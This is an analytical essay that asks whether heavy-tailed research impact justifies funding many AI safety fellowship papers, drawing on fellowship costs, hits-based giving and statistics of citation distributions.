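# Does the heavy-tailed impact of research justify producing many AI safety papers?

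## What is the argument for producing many safety papers?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers never intended. Some of it comes from small grants and from fellowships, in which newcomers spend weeks or months on a mentored research project. These projects are short and numerous, and most are meant to produce a conference paper, a preprint (a paper posted online without waiting for peer review) or a post on a research forum. The obvious weakness of producing so many papers is that few of them influence anyone.

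A common defense grants the weakness and denies that it matters. Most of the value of research comes from a few exceptional results, the defense runs, and since nobody knows beforehand which projects will yield them, a field should make many cheap attempts and write off the failures. Spelled out, this takes five premises:

1. A few results account for most of the impact of research.
2. Nobody can pick out in advance the projects that will produce them.
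3. Each project is cheap.
4. A failed project costs little beyond its own budget.
5. Once an important result exists, people notice it and use it.

### A ten-project example

Suppose a funder pays for ten projects at $40,000 each. Nine produce work worth $10,000 to the field, and the tenth produces work worth $1 million. (These figures are invented, and putting a dollar value on research is a simplification.) The typical project returns only a quarter of its cost, but the program as a whole returns $1,090,000 on $400,000, more than twice what it cost. The tenth project accounts for 92% of that return.

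Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough for a few cases to make up much of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since the tallest of ten people contributes only a little more than a tenth of their combined height. The heavy-tailed distributions that come up most often for research are power laws and log-normals. A "hit" here means a rare result worth many times as much as the typical project.

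The example also shows how much the argument depends on each premise. Without the heavy tail, if the best project were worth $50,000 instead of $1 million, the ten projects would return $140,000 on $400,000, and no number of further attempts would make up the loss.

If the second premise fails, the program may still be worth more than it costs, but a more selective program would have a higher net value. A selection signal is any information available before funding or publication that helps to rank projects, such as an application score or a review. If a funder could use a signal to drop five of the nine failures and keep the hit, the cost would halve to $200,000 and the program would lose only $50,000 of value. With these numbers, even a weak signal is worth something, provided that using it does not mean dropping the hit.

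The third premise has a break-even point of $109,000 per project, above which the ten projects cost more than they return. The fourth also has a break-even point, which depends on how much the failures cost other people. Papers take time from readers, reviewers and mentors, including the time spent deciding not to read them. Some papers are also weak, meaning that their claims are wrong, poorly supported or of no use to others. (Having few citations does not by itself make a paper weak.) If the nine failures each cost other people more than about $77,000, the program does net harm. A false result that three other teams build on could reach that figure much more easily than a paper nobody opens.

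For the fifth premise, the program breaks even when the hit has a 31% chance of being found and used. This premise may interact with the others, because readers have limited time and producing more papers could lower the chance that anyone finds the hit.

All of these sums should also use counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. If another group would have found the same hit six months later, the program deserves credit only for getting it six months sooner, which may be worth far less than a million dollars.

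### What fellowships cost and produce

MATS, a research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, gives each fellow twelve weeks with a mentor, a research manager, a stipend of $1,250 a week and $2,000 a week for computing. The stipend and computing come to $39,000 per fellow, before housing, meals, staff and the mentor's time. Fellows can apply for a further six to twelve months of funding, and more than 80% of them get it. MATS counts 631 participants since late 2021 and more than 220 papers. The papers have over 19,000 citations in total and an h-index of 59, meaning 59 of them have at least 59 citations each.

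Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship for outside researchers. Mentors pitch project ideas, fellows choose among them and shape them, and the stated aim is a public output such as a paper. Computing alone costs about $15,000 a month, or $60,000 per fellow over the program, which is more than half of the break-even budget in the example. Of the more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 65% have published work from the fellowship. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page reports a figure of over 80% for one earlier cohort.

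Many other programs follow the same pattern. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026. At the MATS rate of roughly one paper for every three participants, they would produce about 700 to 870 papers. This extrapolation is crude because MATS offers more time and money than many other programs and its recent fellows have not finished publishing.

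Fellowships train researchers as well as produce papers. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company full-time. Training people could justify a fellowship even if nobody read its papers, but that is a separate argument, and the evidence for it is thin. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programs, found none that had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. People who win a place may well have entered the field anyway.

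### Karnofsky's case for hits

The language of hits comes from philanthropy, which took it from venture capital. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) explained the approach on behalf of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organization he led. He was willing to fund work with a more than 90% chance of failure if its expected value, the sum of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, was high enough. He compared two grants of $1 million. One was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He treated them as equally promising because both had an expected value of 500 deaths prevented. Hits-based funding applies the same reasoning to a portfolio, accepting a high rate of failure because a few successes should do enough good to justify all the grants.

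As evidence, he cited the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. He argued that one such success would make up for a large number of failed projects. In a footnote, he conceded that survivorship bias is possible, since nobody has counted the failures for each success. He answered that he did not draw the examples from a huge pool, because these donors would have appeared on short lists of the prominent philanthropists in their areas, which addresses part of the worry. The examples show that such successes happen, but without the number of failures we can't tell how much funders spent for each one.

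In a talk that GiveWell (2017) published as a transcript, Karnofsky described making ten bets, being content for nine to have no impact, and relying on a tenth that nobody can identify beforehand. That passage alone seems to support producing many papers, but the rest of the talk emphasizes choosing bets carefully. He thinks hits are "probably hard to predict", yet he also believes that some high-risk projects are much more promising than others, and he spends a long section on how to find them. He says a funder should know a field deeply or trust someone who does, ask what a project could achieve at best and what damage it could do at worst, and prefer strong leaders to unremarkable people whose plans happen to appeal to the funder. He thinks the choice of target matters more because successes are rare, since it then makes a great difference whether those few successes are enormous or merely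 worthy.

The foundation's procedure was consistent with this. According to the GiveWell transcript, each program officer (the staff member in charge of one area) was to aim to put half of the money into grants that the two final decision-makers found convincing. Another 40% could go to grants they could imagine finding convincing if they knew more. Only the remaining 10% had no such requirement.

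Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy under the foundation's new name, is stricter still. It requires clear goals and legible outputs, and it treats a strong track record as a predictor of later results. It also warns that failed high-risk bets can have real downsides and that estimates of such bets' value tend to be too high. The funder most closely associated with hits accepts the first of the five premises, accepts the second only in part, and does not take the fourth for granted. The third premise hardly figures. Coefficient Giving sometimes offers grantees more money than they asked for, which is the opposite of spreading a budget thinly.

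In one passage of the 2016 essay, Karnofsky prefers a world where individuals pursue the ideas that excite them, and the better ideas gain support as evidence comes in, over a world where everybody first agrees on what to pursue. This favors variety and many independent judgments. It also depends on the fifth premise, because better ideas gain support only if somebody can see that they are better.

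Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, by Żurek's count, so their organizers can fairly claim to choose their bets. But they mostly select people, and whether anyone screens the projects or the finished papers as strictly depends on the mentor. Karnofsky's essay therefore supports tolerating failure in carefully chosen work, and a program that cites it to justify producing many low-effort papers needs to provide further argument.

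### The argument in use

In a forum discussion of the Anthropic program, a critic objected that two papers from a recent round were not primarily about safety. One found that reasoning models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason for longer. The other described a way of training models on tasks that have no labelled answers, which the critic expected to advance AI capabilities. A defender replied that it was not a big concern if a sixth of the projects ended up outside safety and another sixth served both safety and capabilities. The defender's first reason was that "research is hits-based". Other reasons included that research tends to drift from its original plan and that about thirty times as much money already goes into capabilities.

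This is a narrower claim than the full defense of volume. It justifies tolerating some off-target work in a program with selected fellows and experienced mentors, but not running more projects. It also leaves part of the complaint unanswered, because the critic feared that the training method would succeed. The worst outcome in the ten-project example was a result of little value. If some results do harm, a few may be extremely harmful, and the fourth premise has to rule those out.

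In the comments under *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a participant arguing MATS's side made a broader version of the argument. They wrote that anyone who expects catastrophe by default might want to fund many speculative interventions, because the possible gain outweighs the possible loss. Here the fourth premise follows from pessimism, because a failed project can hardly make things worse if they will go badly anyway. Someone who thinks the outcome is still open has less reason to accept that premise.

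### How many papers there are

The machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. The annual number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026 it had reached 999 before NeurIPS, or 8.3% of the papers accepted that year up to then. The category has a fuzzy boundary, and its largest group, 657 papers on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), includes work that some safety researchers would leave out.

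Fellowships directly account for few of these papers, so most would remain even if every fellowship closed. MATS was the primary organization on 48 papers, about 2% of the total. No other organization had more, though the Mila institute had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be checked had one. Even if the matching missed a tenth of the links, most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations.

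However, the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and forum posts, and much safety research appears only in those forms. MATS alone claims more than 220 papers, while the count includes 48 on which it was the primary organization. Some of the others had a different lead organization or still await conference publication, but conference figures seem to capture only a modest part of what fellowships write.

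### Funding a project and publishing its result

The argument for producing many papers is about what to fund, but people often apply it to what to publish. Funders have to decide before there are any results. By the time a team decides whether to publish, it knows whether the experiment worked, how large the effect was and whether it held up under the obvious checks. Someone can consistently doubt that hits can be predicted from proposals and still think that many failures can be recognized once the work is done.

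If the ten teams in the example published only the hit, the field would keep the million dollars of value, lose at most $90,000 from the other nine papers, and save whatever attention those papers would have taken. The case for funding ten projects would be just as strong, but publishing all ten papers needs a further reason. The teams may be poor judges of their own work, so holding back nine papers risks holding back the hit. Publishing a failed attempt may also spare another team from repeating it, but only if the report is reliable and the other team can find it.

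Another reason to publish is that papers can help fellows get hired. The defender of the Anthropic program asked whether fellows who had spent months on a project and found something interesting outside safety should not publish, and have nothing to show for their time. The defender added that the safety observations in the paper would also go unpublished. An employer could judge a fellow from an unpublished write-up. Other researchers would need the safety observations to be public, though a short note might serve as well as a full paper.

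## How unevenly is impact spread across papers?

The first premise of the defense is that a few results account for most of the impact of research. Nobody can measure impact directly, so most of the evidence comes from citations. Citation counts are very uneven, both in science as a whole and in AI. But the value of research may not be equally uneven, and there are hardly any citation figures for AI safety.

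### Power laws and log-normals

A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x raised to a fixed negative power:

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α, for x ≥ m

Here m is the smallest value the law covers and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the chance by 2^α, however large x is. With α = 2, a quarter of the papers that pass 1,000 citations also pass 2,000, and a quarter of those that pass 10,000 also pass 20,000. The probability density falls with the exponent α + 1, as *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) points out. Many papers report α + 1 rather than α, so a published exponent of 3 often means a tail exponent of 2.

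If α is above 1, the top fraction p of cases holds p^(1 − 1/α) of the total. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives this formula for wealth. The 80/20 rule, in which the top 20% hold 80%, corresponds to an α of about 1.16. At α = 1 or below, the mean is infinite and nearly all of the total is in the extreme tail.

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

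f(x) = exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (xσ√(2π))

Only σ affects how concentrated the total is. The top fraction p holds Φ(σ − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top fraction begins (2.33 for the top 1%). The mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. These formulas give the following shares:

| Distribution | Top 20% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
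|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 37% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 56% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.2 | 64% | 13% | 2.9% |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 88% | 37% | 14% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 45% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 10% |
| Power law, α = 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 39% |

A funder learns very little from hearing that a distribution is heavy-tailed, because every log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. That includes one with σ = 0.1, in which the top 1% of papers would have 1.3% of the total impact.

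A log-normal distribution with σ = 1 and a power law with α = 2 give the top 1% almost the same share of total impact but very different odds of extreme values. A value at least ten times the median turns up about once in 94 draws from the log-normal and once in 200 from the power law. At a hundred times the median, the odds are about one in 480,000 for the log-normal and one in 20,000 for the power law. At a thousand times, they are about one in 400 billion and one in two million, so anyone hoping for a result that large needs to know which distribution applies.

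### Why the data rarely settle the matter

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a log-normal bends downward. When σ is large, the bend is slight and can be hard to see over the range of a real dataset. In *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012), artificial data from a log-normal with σ = 2 looked reasonably like a power law over a wide range of sample sizes.

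*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) describes a more careful method, in which researchers estimate α and the value above which the power law is supposed to hold, then check whether the data could plausibly have come from such a law. Even if the data pass, another distribution may fit as well or better, so *Power laws in citation distributions* (2014), a study of articles in the Scopus database, compares the power law with five alternatives, including the log-normal.

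The comparison uses a likelihood ratio test. Its statistic R is the log-likelihood of the data under the power law minus the log-likelihood under the alternative, so a positive R favors the power law. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) explains in an appendix on the method that the sign of R alone is unreliable, because R also varies by chance from sample to sample. When R is close to zero, we can't tell from the data which distribution fits better.

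It is often hard to rule out a power law for citations, even when the true distribution is something else, because the test depends on the most-cited papers, which are scarce. A sample of 10,000 papers has only ten in its top 0.1%.

### Citations across science

In *How Popular is Your Paper?*, Redner examined 783,339 papers published in 1981. Of these, 47% (368,110) had no citations, and 81% had ten or fewer. Citation counts among highly cited papers seemed to follow a power law with a tail exponent of about 2, but no single function described the whole range.

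*Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* covers a longer period and reaches a different result for physics. It includes 353,268 papers in one family of journals from 1893 to 2003, with 3.1 million citations among them. A log-normal distribution fits the citation counts well over much of their range.

Raw citation counts are hard to compare across fields because fields differ in how often their papers cite one another. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field. The distributions for different disciplines then looked similar, and a single log-normal with σ² = 1.3 fitted all of them. With that σ (1.14), the top 20% of papers hold about 62% of citations and the top 1% about 12%. A later paper, *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020), collects similar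 estimates for journals, fields and institutions, nearly all with σ between 1 and 1.2.

A larger check contradicted the claim that every field has the same distribution. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) found fairly similar distributions in many fields, but quite a few exceptions. If the distributions were identical after adjusting for field averages, the top 10% of all papers would consist of the top 10% from each field. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, reports that this is not the case. It also describes a 2012 correction in which two of the original researchers raised each field's adjusted counts to an estimated power. Raising a log-normal variable to a power changes its σ, so the correction implies that citations are spread more unevenly in some fields than in others.

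The shape of the top of the citation distribution is uncertain, even where a log-normal fits the rest. In *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014), most papers followed a log-normal, but the most cited seemed to follow a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.8. The most cited quarter of an institution's papers received about three quarters of its citations.

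Impact is also uneven within single careers. Petersen, Stanley and Succi (2011), in *Statistical regularities in the rank-citation profile of scientists*, ranked the papers of 200 distinguished professors and 100 assistant professors by citations. In the average profile of the 100 most prominent scientists, citations were roughly proportional to rank to the power −0.92, so the tenth paper had about an eighth as many citations as the first. Differences between strong and weak researchers therefore can't explain all of the skew. Even if a fellowship admitted only excellent people, most of its citations would still go to a few of their papers.

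### Citations in AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) use "AI papers" to mean papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology that used AI as a tool. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where most research on AI itself appears. Among the AI papers, the top 22.2% received 80% of the citations and the top 54.1% received 95%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers have the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper has them all, was 0.754, compared with 0.690 for papers that did not use AI.

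Two distributions can give the same headline share of citations to the top papers but differ widely in how much goes to the biggest hits. A power law with α = 1.17 and a log-normal with σ = 1.61 would both give the top 22.2% of papers 80% of the citations, and both have a Gini coefficient of about 0.74. But the top 1% would hold about half of all citations under the power law and 24% under the log-normal, and the top 0.1% would hold 36% under the power law and 7% under the log-normal. The log-normal is closer to the other published figure, since it would give the top 54.1% of papers 96% of the citations, while the power law would give them 91%. But that figure mostly concerns papers near the middle, and the far tail may follow a different curve.

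For AI research, *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compiled 60,406 full-length papers from seven leading conferences on AI and language processing between 2014 and 2024. The Gini coefficient of citations for each conference and year was between 0.6 and 0.8. If citation counts are log-normal, that range corresponds to a σ of about 1.2 to 1.8, which is at or above the usual values for science. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) looked at the citations that computer science papers of all kinds received within a year, and found that their Gini coefficient was between 0.60 and 0.69 and rose after 2017.

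ICLR, one of the seven conferences, had a mean of 230 citations per paper and a median of 35. In a log-normal distribution with that mean and median, σ is about 1.94 and the top 1% of papers would receive 35% of citations. About 29% of papers would have more than 100 citations, close to the 27% that Ma and colleagues counted. However, part of the spread is due to age, because the sample mixes papers from 2014, which have had a decade to collect citations, with papers from 2024.

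The citation distribution also depends on which papers are counted. *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?* (Dong, Johnson and Chawla, 2016) used a database of 2.1 million computer science papers published up to 2012, of which only 7.4% had more than 50 citations. ICLR papers have passed competitive peer review, which many fellowship papers never do, so an ICLR distribution probably overstates the typical fellowship paper's citations.

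In the ten-project example, the typical project was worth $10,000 and cost $40,000, so the average project had to be worth at least four times the typical one for the program to break even. The ratio in that example was 10.9. If value were distributed like ICLR citations, the ratio would be 6.6, and the program would return about $66,000 per project. With the σ² of 1.3 from Radicchi and colleagues, the ratio would be 1.9, and the program would lose about half its money. If value is log-normal, the program breaks even at a σ of about 1.67, which is within the range of measured values.

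Hits were also too common in the example, where one project in ten was worth a hundred times the typical one. In the log-normal for ICLR, only about one paper in 110 reaches a hundred times the median. With σ = 1.2, about one in 16,000 does.

### Factors that multiply

Apart from citation data, one reason to expect a heavy tail in the value of research is that the factors a project depends on may multiply. These factors are the researcher's judgment about what to work on, technical skill, time, computing, collaborators and persistence. If they simply added up, plenty of one could offset a shortage of another, and the totals of many projects would tend toward a bell curve. On the multiplicative account, a researcher with excellent judgment but no time produces nothing, and the best projects are those that happen to be good on every count.

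Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a log-normal distribution because the logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms tends toward a bell curve. *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* gives the example of fragment sizes after someone hammers a rock many times.

The tail is heavier when the factors vary more. Suppose there are five independent factors, and a project that is one standard deviation better on any one of them is worth 70% more. Then σ is √5 × ln 1.7, or about 1.2, close to the usual value for citations. If the difference is only 10% per factor, σ is about 0.2 and the top 1% of projects hold 1.7% of the value. The spread is wider if the factors are positively correlated, for instance if the most skilled fellows also get the best mentors and the most compute.

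So the multiplicative account makes some skew in value plausible, but showing that a few projects dominate would require estimates of how much each factor matters. A fellowship might also narrow the differences in value by giving every fellow similar time, mentoring and computing. This should raise the typical result and make the best results less exceptional by comparison.

### Citations that bring more citations

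Citations can also become very uneven among papers of equal quality. Researchers often find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so a paper that already has many citations is easier to find and gets cited more. Network scientists call this preferential attachment.

Suppose two equally good papers appear on the same day, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability proportional to its citations so far plus one. After 100 citations, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely, so one paper gets at least 90 of them more than a fifth of the time. If each citation were an independent coin toss, that would practically never happen. Luck decides which paper gets ahead early, and that lead makes the paper more likely to get later citations, so the gap tends to last and grow.

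With a steady stream of new papers, the distribution of citations develops a heavy tail. Its form depends on how quickly a paper's rate of new citations grows with k, the number of citations it already has. *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* explains that a rate proportional to k leads to a power law. A rate that grows slightly more slowly, k / (1 + a ln k) with a positive constant a, leads to a log-normal.

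It is hard to infer the value of papers from the shape of their citation distribution, because different processes can produce the same shape. Multiplying factors of quality produces a log-normal distribution, and so does a slightly weakened form of preferential attachment among papers of equal quality. Both processes probably affect citation counts. A better paper is more likely to get the first few citations, so the ranking may reflect quality even when the size of the gaps between citation counts does not.

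A paper's citation count can overstate its counterfactual impact. Suppose two teams publish similar methods a month apart, and the earlier paper gets 1,000 citations while the later one gets 50. If the earlier team had never been funded, most of the researchers who cited its paper would have used and cited the other one. The grant therefore advanced the work by a month, even though the earlier paper has twenty times as many citations.

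### What exists for AI safety

No one seems to have published how citations are distributed among individual AI safety papers. The closest data for fellowships are the MATS totals, which give a mean of about 86 citations per paper and a minimum for how concentrated the citations are. Since the h-index is 59, none of the 160 or so papers outside the top 59 has more than 59 citations. Those papers together have at most about 9,500 of the 19,000 citations, so the top 27% of papers have at least about half. The median is 59 or lower, and the true concentration could be much higher than this minimum.

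If we assume citations are log-normal, the same figures give a σ of about 1.7 and a median of about 21 citations. The top 20% of papers would then hold about 80% of citations, and the top 1% about a quarter. But a log-normal has two parameters, so two figures will always fit it, and the fit doesn't test whether citations are log-normal. The papers also differ in age, and MATS shares credit for many of them with other organizations. The estimate for this one program is consistent with the AI conferences. Its ratio of mean to median is about 4.2, barely above the break-even ratio in the ten-project example.

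Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected a broader dataset of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and language models to classify 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this research than any of the universities.

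The reported averages per paper cover all the generative AI research, with no separate figures for safety. When credit for each paper is divided among institutions by their share of its authors, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22. OpenAI averaged 278 and Google DeepMind 72. These differences could reflect better research, more computing power or the attention that a famous company's work receives, and the averages can't separate those causes.

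Because citations are heavy-tailed, one missing paper can change these averages substantially. Strauss and colleagues note that this dataset seems to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. That paper had 13,000 citations, while all the OpenAI papers in the dataset had 17,709 combined. Including it would raise OpenAI's mean from 278 to about 470, and that one paper would account for 42% of the company's citations.

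An older study, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), has the same limitation. It counted papers up to 2019 by topic but did not report how citations were distributed among them. The evidence on AI safety consists of one program's totals, which let us calculate a minimum degree of concentration, and institutional averages for a wider category of research. Given this evidence, the distribution of citations is likely skewed, but we know almost nothing about its far tail.

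### What citations leave out

Citations count mentions by other authors, so they miss much of what people hope AI safety research will achieve. If engineers at a company adopt a monitoring method and never write about it, the paper behind the method gains no citations. There also can't be many citations in an area where hardly anyone publishes. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole dataset, although these are standard parts of deployed AI products. Some organizations also keep their research private. Juric and colleagues give the example of MIRI, an AI safety institute that decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons.

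Influence on policy is just as hard to see. A report that persuades a regulator to require a test may affect every large developer but gain only one citation, or none, from the regulation. Citations also undercount negative results, because if a paper convinces ten teams that an idea won't work, they don't write the papers that would have cited it.

Citation counts also include both criticism and praise. A false result can collect citations from researchers who build on it and then from those who refute it. Strauss and colleagues list the instruction-following paper among the alignment research that helped bring OpenAI's products to prominence, so its citations reflect its usefulness for building commercial models as well as any contribution to safety. Someone who worries about the pace of AI development might count part of that influence as harm, which a citation count can't show because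 it can't fall below zero.

Citation counts also depend on how many people work on a topic. A paper on a popular method has thousands of potential citers, while one on a risk that twenty people study has twenty. Radicchi and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the average for its field, which helps when comparing disciplines, but this is harder to do for AI safety because the field is small and has no agreed boundaries. Dong and colleagues also warn, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A fellowship that judged its projects by their citations would give fellows a reason to choose popular topics.

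Skewed citation counts therefore don't establish that risk reduction is skewed too. Risk reduction could be more concentrated than citations, for example if most papers change nothing and a single method protects every major AI system. It could also be less concentrated, if a safe system depends on dozens of contributions and one survey article gets the citations for all of them. A paper can't remove more risk than exists, so its impact has an upper limit. If the total risk of a catastrophe were 10% and a typical paper lowered it by a thousandth of a percentage point, the best possible paper would be worth at most 10,000 typical ones. This limit rules out the infinite tail of a pure power law, but it is too high to constrain the impact of ordinary hits much.

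How concentrated value is among papers depends heavily on how value relates to citations. If citations follow a log-normal distribution with σ = 1.2 and a paper's value is proportional to its citations raised to some power, the top 1% of papers hold 4% of the value when the power is one half, 13% when it is 1 (the same as their share of citations), and 53% when it is 2. A funder who expects the value of safety projects to be as skewed as citations is assuming a power of 1. Nobody has estimated this power for AI safety, and a single one may not exist, since some highly cited papers could have negative value.

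## Do heavy-tailed returns favor more projects or better-chosen ones?

Suppose the value of safety projects is about as skewed as citations are. The defense infers that a field should run many of them. A heavy tail supports that inference only under further conditions, and it also raises the return to choosing projects well. (The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for any real program.)

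### When the values add up

If every project contributes something separate, a program is worth the sum of its projects. N projects with a mean value of m then have an expected total of N × m, however heavy the tail. The mean has to be finite, which the upper limit on any paper's impact ensures. In the ten-project example, nine failures and one hit returned $1,090,000. Ten solid projects worth $109,000 each would have returned the same amount, and the case for funding another ten would have been just as good.

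If each project costs c, the expected net value is N × (m − c), so adding projects raises it when m is above c and lowers it when m is below c, whether the tail is heavy or thin. The defense can use the heavy tail to explain how m can be above c even though nearly every project anyone has looked at was worth less than it cost. That answers the complaint that most papers have no influence, but it gives no extra reason to fund more of them.

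Running more projects does make the total more reliable. If one project in a hundred is a hit, a program of ten has about a 10% chance of producing at least one, while a program of 300 has about a 95% chance. A funder who couldn't tolerate ending up with nothing might pay for that reliability. But a funder who goes by expected value, as Karnofsky does, gains nothing from it, because the expected number of hits per dollar is the same for both programs.

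### When only the best result counts

Sometimes people use one result and ignore the rest. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) models an economy that tries many ideas and uses only the most productive. In such cases, a program is only as valuable as its best project, so the tail matters a great deal.

If F(x) is the chance that one project is worth x or less, the chance that all N are worth x or less is F(x)^N. Averaging over that distribution gives the expected best. For a power law with a minimum of 1, Carpentier and Valko (2026), in *Extreme bandits*, give a formula that becomes accurate as N grows:

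expected best ≈ Γ(1 − 1/α) × N^(1/α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For α = 2 the first term is √π, so the expected best is about 1.77√N, or 17.7 for 100 projects and 35.4 for 400.

The exponential distribution has a much thinner tail. With a mean of 1, the expected best of N projects is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, as *Online Pen Testing* (2022) proves. This sum is 5.19 for 100 projects and 6.57 for 400. Quadrupling the number of projects therefore raises the expected best result by only 27% under the exponential, compared with doubling it under the power law.

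The difference comes from how much a new record exceeds the old one. Whatever the distribution, the Nth project has a 1 in N chance of being the best so far. Under the exponential, a new record beats the old one by 1 on average, however high the old one was. Under the power law with α = 2, a new record is on average twice the old one.

A log-normal distribution falls between these cases, but for programs of this size it behaves much like the power law. With σ = 1.2, the median value of the best of 400 projects is 1.7 times that of the best of 100. With σ = 1.7, roughly what the MATS citation totals imply, the ratio is 2.2. So whether citations follow a power law or a log-normal matters little to a funder choosing between 100 projects and 400.

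An additional project adds less value when only the best result counts than when values add up. Suppose projects follow the power law with α = 2, are worth at least $40,000 each and $80,000 on average, and cost $4,000 each. If the values add up, every project is worth funding. If only the best counts, the Nth project raises the expected best by about $35,400/√N, which falls below $4,000 after 78 projects, so the funder should stop there. With an exponential distribution that also has a mean of $80,000, the Nth project adds $80,000/N, and the funder should stop at 20. The heavy tail therefore justifies about four times as many projects as the thin one.

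A funder who cares only about the best result should also choose different kinds of projects from one who cares about the total. Carpentier and Valko study a searcher who repeatedly chooses which of several sources to sample, hoping to find the single largest value. In the long run, the searcher should sample the source with the heaviest tail, which often has a small mean. Suppose safe projects follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3, and speculative ones follow a power law with α = 2 and a mean of 2. The safe projects have the higher expected total for any number of projects. In a program of ten, they also have the higher expected best, 8.8 against 5.7. The speculative projects overtake them at about 65 projects, and at 400 their expected best is 35.4, against 19.7 for the safe ones.

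Finding the source with the heaviest tail takes data, though. Carpentier and Valko's algorithm samples every source a minimum number of times before favoring any. A fellowship with a dozen past projects on each topic has little chance of identifying which topic has the heaviest tail.

### Which case fits safety research

Safety research contains both cases. Two methods for detecting the same kind of deception in a model are partly substitutes, so a developer that adopts the better one may have little use for the other. A method for detecting deception and a test for dangerous biological knowledge do different jobs, so their values roughly add up.

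A reasonable simplification is to count only the best result on each problem and add these up across problems. Take 400 projects that follow the power law with α = 2. If they all work on one problem, the best has an expected value of 35.4. If they split evenly across 20 equally important problems, each problem gets 20 projects and an expected best of about 8, for a total of about 160. The second program is worth more than four times as much as the first, with the same number of projects and the same tail. If fellows tend to choose whatever topic is popular that year, a larger program will look more like the first.

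The simplification sometimes undervalues results other than the best. Developers can stack several imperfect safeguards, so the second-best detector still adds something, and a failed attempt may help somebody else succeed. The simplification may also overvalue the best results, because some safety measures work only together. If a system is safe only when its monitoring, security and training all work, a brilliant result on one of them is worth little until the others are adequate, and funding should go to the weakest of the three.

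### Cheap trials that someone can stop

One well-developed argument that heavy tails favor many small attempts, even when their values add up, comes from A/B testing, in which a company shows a change to some of its users and compares their behavior with everyone else's. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) consider a firm that has a limited number of users to divide among tests. The firm adopts every idea that tests well enough, and the gains from the adopted ideas add up.

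If the tail exponent of the ideas' true effects is above 3 and users are scarce, the firm should run a few large tests. A small test is almost useless in this case because it is too noisy to change anyone's mind about an idea that is probably mediocre. If the exponent is below 3, the firm should test every idea with a small sample, because most of the value comes from a few enormous effects that even a crude test can detect. Larger tests mainly help detect subtle effects, which contribute less of the total value.

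Azevedo and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.15 for the main measure of search success in data from 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine. They calculated that running 20% more tests with correspondingly smaller samples would raise the expected gain by about 18%. They warn against extrapolating from Bing to newer products or to different settings, such as anti-poverty programs.

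This result may depend less on the heavy tail than it first appears. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) studied tests at Netflix, assuming that the effects followed a normal distribution, which has a very thin tail. They found that if testing cost nothing, Netflix should still run far more tests than it did. With a fixed cost per test, the best number was still at least several times the current one in every scenario they tried, on the condition that the quality of ideas stays the same as the number of tests grows.

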